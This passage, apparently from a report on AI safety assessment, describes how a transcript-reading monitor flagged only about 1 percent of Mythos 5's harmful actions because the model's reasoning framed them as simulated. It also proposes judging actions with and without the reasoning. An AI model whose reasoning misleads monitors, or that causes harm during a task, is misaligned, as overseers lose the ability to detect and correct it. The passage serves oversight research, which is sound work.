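Visible reasoning can also mislead the reader. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as simulated and therefore harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But the research model's reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably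 have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

A monitor should therefore judge the actions with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either judgment is concerning. That would help with detection, but a transcript alone may not be enough to tell whether a model was mistaken or reckless. For its September assessment, Anthropic relied mainly on reading the models' actions and reasoning. It also questioned the models, examined their internal states, and replayed decisions after changing what a model saw. It is less certain how to interpret the internal states and the replays. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but repeating the replays also requires access to the model.
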